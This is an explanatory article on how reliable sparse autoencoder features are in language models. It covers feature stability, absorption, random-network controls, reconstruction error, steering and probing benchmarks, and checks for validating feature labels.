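The best reply comes from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), which trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature's decoder direction reappeared. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75 percent of the other runs. Most features appeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The figure may be higher here because the autoencoders were smaller and the matching test, which ignored the encoder, was looser.

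The features that rarely reappeared also mattered less. They are active less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable feature to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable features still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. Many of the unstable features respond to fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their labels, compared with 11 percent for stable features.

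As a group, the unstable features cover much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they aren't just noise. Each one may be like an axis on a map. If a village is 3 km east and 4 km north of a crossroads, a surveyor who tilts the axes can describe it as 5 km along one axis and 0 km along the other. The choice of axes is arbitrary and doesn't change where the village is. If an unstable feature is arbitrary in the same way, it makes sense to interpret the group but not the single feature.

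### When "cat" absorbs "animal"

Features also depend on the size of the autoencoder, as when one San Francisco feature split into eleven. Such splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature for words that start with a small "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". The boundary between them is easy to understand, and together they cover the same words as a single feature would.

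Other features are harder to tell apart. Ronge and colleagues examined five coffee features in a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with labels such as "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to coffee and its cultural significance". They chose ten terms to fit each label. If the labels captured real differences, each feature should have responded to its own terms more than the other four did. Only two of the five passed this test. The drinks feature was at a disadvantage because it needs a phrase like "cup of" to respond, and it was tested on short terms such as "Pinot Noir". Even so, the labels clearly didn't help much in telling the features apart.

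Chanin and colleagues identified a worse problem, which they call absorption. It arises when one property implies another, as being a cat implies being an animal. Suppose a model represents "animal" along a direction a and "cat" along a perpendicular direction c, both of length 1. A text about a dog has the activations a, and a text about a cat has a + c. An autoencoder could learn the two directions separately, or it could learn a cat feature with the direction (a + c)/√2, which includes "animal", and an animal feature that stays inactive on cats.

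| Text | Separate: animal, cat | Absorbed: animal, cat |
|---|---|---|
| About a dog | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| About a cat | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |

Both versions reconstruct the activations exactly, since √2 times (a + c)/√2 is a + c. But on the cat text the feature activations add up to 2 in the first version and √2, about 1.41, in the second. The sparsity penalty therefore favours absorption, which produces an "animal" feature that responds to dogs and horses but never to cats.

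The strongest examples of this feature would all be animals, so the label would look right. The label score wouldn't reveal the gap either, because it takes its positive examples from texts on which the feature is already active. To find the gap, one needs two measures:

precision = active cases that fit the label / all active cases  
recall = active cases that fit the label / all cases that fit the label

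The feature could have a precision of 100 percent for cats but a recall of only 70 percent.

Chanin and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that appears to respond to words that begin with S but is inactive on "short", where a feature for that word is active instead. The model can still name the first letter of "short", so the team removed features one at a time to see which mattered. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the correct letter's score. After they removed the part of its direction that a probe associated with an initial S, removing the rest had no significant effect, so the "short" feature had also been supplying the first letter.

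They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser ones. Their method counts only cases where a single feature takes over, so it probably misses some. *DECODE* gives another example. One of its researchers compared two features whose labels had each seemed fine, and found that the first responded to "station", "static" and "Stanford" but not to "state", while the second responded only to "state".

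Absorption persisted at every size and sparsity that Chanin and colleagues tried, but it is predictable because it affects special cases of a broader property. For example, a fairy-tale feature could be inactive on Cinderella if she has her own feature, and this is easy to test. The information isn't lost, so the model can still represent a cat as an animal when the "animal" feature is inactive.

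### Features from untrained networks

A network with random weights hasn't learned anything about cats. If an autoencoder finds features in it with labels as convincing as those from a trained network, convincing labels can't be evidence of learning. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Label scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the trained versions scored higher in the smallest models.

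Features from a random network can still get correct labels, probably because the network gives a token such as "cat" the same starting vector each time. Traces of that vector survive in later layers, where an autoencoder can find them. The resulting "cat" feature is labeled correctly but reflects only the input text. When each occurrence of a token was given a new random vector instead, label scores fell to about chance.

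The features did differ in how many tokens they responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this by entropy:

H = −Σ pₜ ln pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature active only on "cat" has an entropy of 0. One whose activation is spread equally over "cat", "kitten", "purr" and "猫" has an entropy of 1.39. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models and stayed low in random ones. This supports the view that training produces the more abstract features, although entropy is an imperfect measure of abstraction. A feature with no pattern at all also has high entropy.

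Korznikov and colleagues tried a different control, keeping the trained language model but restricting the autoencoder. In the mildest version, each feature's decoder direction started random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. These restricted autoencoders still averaged 0.87 on label scores, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 versus 0.72 when a single feature had to detect a given property, and 0.73 versus 0.72 on a test of editing facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language people speak there.

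These results are less damaging than they first appear, because the mildest restriction leaves room for learning. A similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular at the start. By comparison, two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder, which determines when a feature is active, could also learn freely. Stricter versions did worse, and with the encoder fixed at random, only about 30 percent of features had label scores above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict against autoencoders.

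### What the reconstruction leaves out

Even a perfect set of labels would describe only what the autoencoder reconstructs. In the middle of Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary autoencoder with 160 active features per token explained 85 percent of the variance in the activations. The remaining 15 percent has no features to label. *RAVEL* (2024) points out that a larger reconstruction error makes the method less faithful to the model.

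To judge whether the missing part matters, researchers often compare the effect of using the reconstruction with the effect of using zeros, as Bricken and colleagues did:

damage = (loss with reconstruction − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

A low damage figure can understate how much the reconstruction harms the model's predictions. Suppose the normal loss is 3, the loss with the reconstruction is 3.35 and the loss with zeros is 10. The damage is 0.35 out of 7, or 5 percent. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token, so an increase of 0.35 multiplies the probability of the right token by e to the power −0.35, or about 0.70, on a typical token. That is a fall of about 30 percent. The damage figure is much smaller because it is measured against setting a whole layer to zero, which is very destructive.

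A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features either. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space, with some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71 percent of the variance. The TopK type recovered 43 percent of the true features and the other three only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common. Real features also vary greatly in frequency, so an autoencoder that performs well overall may miss rare ones.

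Some studies add the error back so that the autoencoder itself doesn't change the output. Chanin and colleagues did this in their removal experiments, and attribution graphs do it too. This makes the interventions more reliable but leaves the error unexplained. If part of a model's fairy-tale framing is in the error, that part will still influence the story after someone removes every fairy-tale feature, and they will wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need the framing.

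### Comparisons with simpler methods

Features could be imperfect and still be the best tool available. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering, found that simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders. A language model gives each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 points for containing the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and being fluent (F), and combines them:

steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

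An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.2. If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is also 0, so a fluent essay about cats gets 0 if the user asked for a train timetable.

*Steering LLMs?* partly rebuts the original results, which understated what the features can do. It found that autoencoders could come close to LoRA, a way of fine-tuning a model by training a small set of additional weights, if researchers used a supervised method to choose and label the features. But that method needs labelled examples, and part of the appeal of autoencoders was that they find features without any.

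Choosing features by their labels is a poor strategy for steering a model. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 autoencoders on three language models and ranked them by label score and by steering score. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the autoencoder with the better labels also steered better in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected if the rankings were unrelated. This fits the distinction between features that respond to a word and features that promote it.

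Wang and colleagues propose choosing features by their effect on the output, measured by how much the probabilities of the most likely next tokens change when each feature is amplified. Steering with features that caused large changes scored an average of 52.52 percent higher than steering with those chosen by the best earlier method, which also used outputs. Among these features, label quality no longer predicted how well steering worked. A feature can therefore be useful for steering without a good label, though a user would still want to know what else it changes.

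Features can also be used to detect things such as harmful intent in users' prompts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that probes restricted to autoencoder features did this worse than ordinary linear probes when the prompts differed from those in training. This result and parallel work led the team to deprioritise basic research on autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* similarly found that autoencoder features sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but that adding them to a collection of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement.

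The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that this isn't a fair test of whether autoencoders find the right features, because even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce a better detector than a probe that can use all the activations. Someone else pointed out that the reconstruction contains less information than the activations, which puts the features at a disadvantage. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggests that the autoencoder missed the relevant concept. The team had also tried several other tasks without success.

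Marks sees more promise in tasks where nobody has the data to train a probe. In one example, a classifier of biographies had learned to rely on gender. Researchers removed the features they recognised as being about gender, without needing examples that isolated gender. But someone later found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepts that this makes the result less impressive but still thinks the approach could help where no such shortcut exists.

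In a replication published in January 2026, Ronge and colleagues found that steering sometimes worked and sometimes failed. Two features, for coffee and sadness, behaved as their labels suggested. The coffee feature, in layer 18, responded to German and Japanese as well as English, and responded more strongly to sentences more closely related to coffee. When it was turned up, the model named coffee as its favourite drink instead of a margarita. Turning up the sadness feature produced a melancholy response to "The best thing that ever happened to me was".

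Other features were sensitive to steering strength. With a tennis feature at strength 1, the favourite sport the model named changed from baseball to soccer, and it became tennis only at strength 2. A feature for coffee and health produced coffee at strength 5 and hot tea at 6, and the grammar began to fail at 8. Steering in early layers often made the output chaotic, while steering in late layers had little effect.

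Ronge and colleagues picked these examples by hand and give no failure rate. They also generated the text with some randomness, so the switch to soccer could be an ordinary variation that any small disturbance might cause. But they argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern for a safety system. They recommend focusing less on what a feature represents and more on predicting what happens when someone changes it.

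That advice suits control better than explanation. Switching Texas to California made a model answer "Sacramento", and removing a graffiti feature improved an image classifier. In both cases, the researchers started from an interpretation, which they used to decide what to change and what to expect. The DeepMind researcher who replied to Marks likewise thought most of the good applications so far were in discovery and generating hypotheses.

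### Checks before accepting "the model represents X"

Someone might cite feature 7427, labeled "references to storytelling or fairy tale motifs", as evidence that Llama 3.1 8B represents fairy-tale framing.

Checking a feature's label starts with a random sample of texts from every part of the feature's activation range, along with how often activations fall in each part. A feature can have fifteen examples that fit its label very well and still activate weakly thousands of times on recipes.

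The next step is to test the label on texts chosen to prove it wrong. To test recall, some should be fairy tales on which the feature might be inactive, such as Cinderella or a tale without the usual opening. Others should test precision by resembling fairy tales, such as an essay about the Brothers Grimm or a report of a royal wedding. It would also help to know whether a similar feature appears after training with a different random seed.

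To show that the model uses the feature, a researcher has to intervene on it, ideally after predicting the result. For example, removing the feature in a tale should make "frog" less likely after "kissed the", and removing it in a hospital report should change little. Removing random features that are about as active gives a fair comparison. Turning the feature up far beyond its normal maximum, as in the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, is less informative.

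The last check is to compare the results with a simple baseline. For detection, the baseline could be a linear probe or a search for phrases such as "once upon a time". For steering, it could be an instruction to write a fairy tale, and for the label score, the same procedure on an untrained copy of the model. If the feature had passed the other checks, a probe that detected fairy tales better wouldn't refute the claim about Llama, but someone who only wants to detect fairy tales should use the probe.
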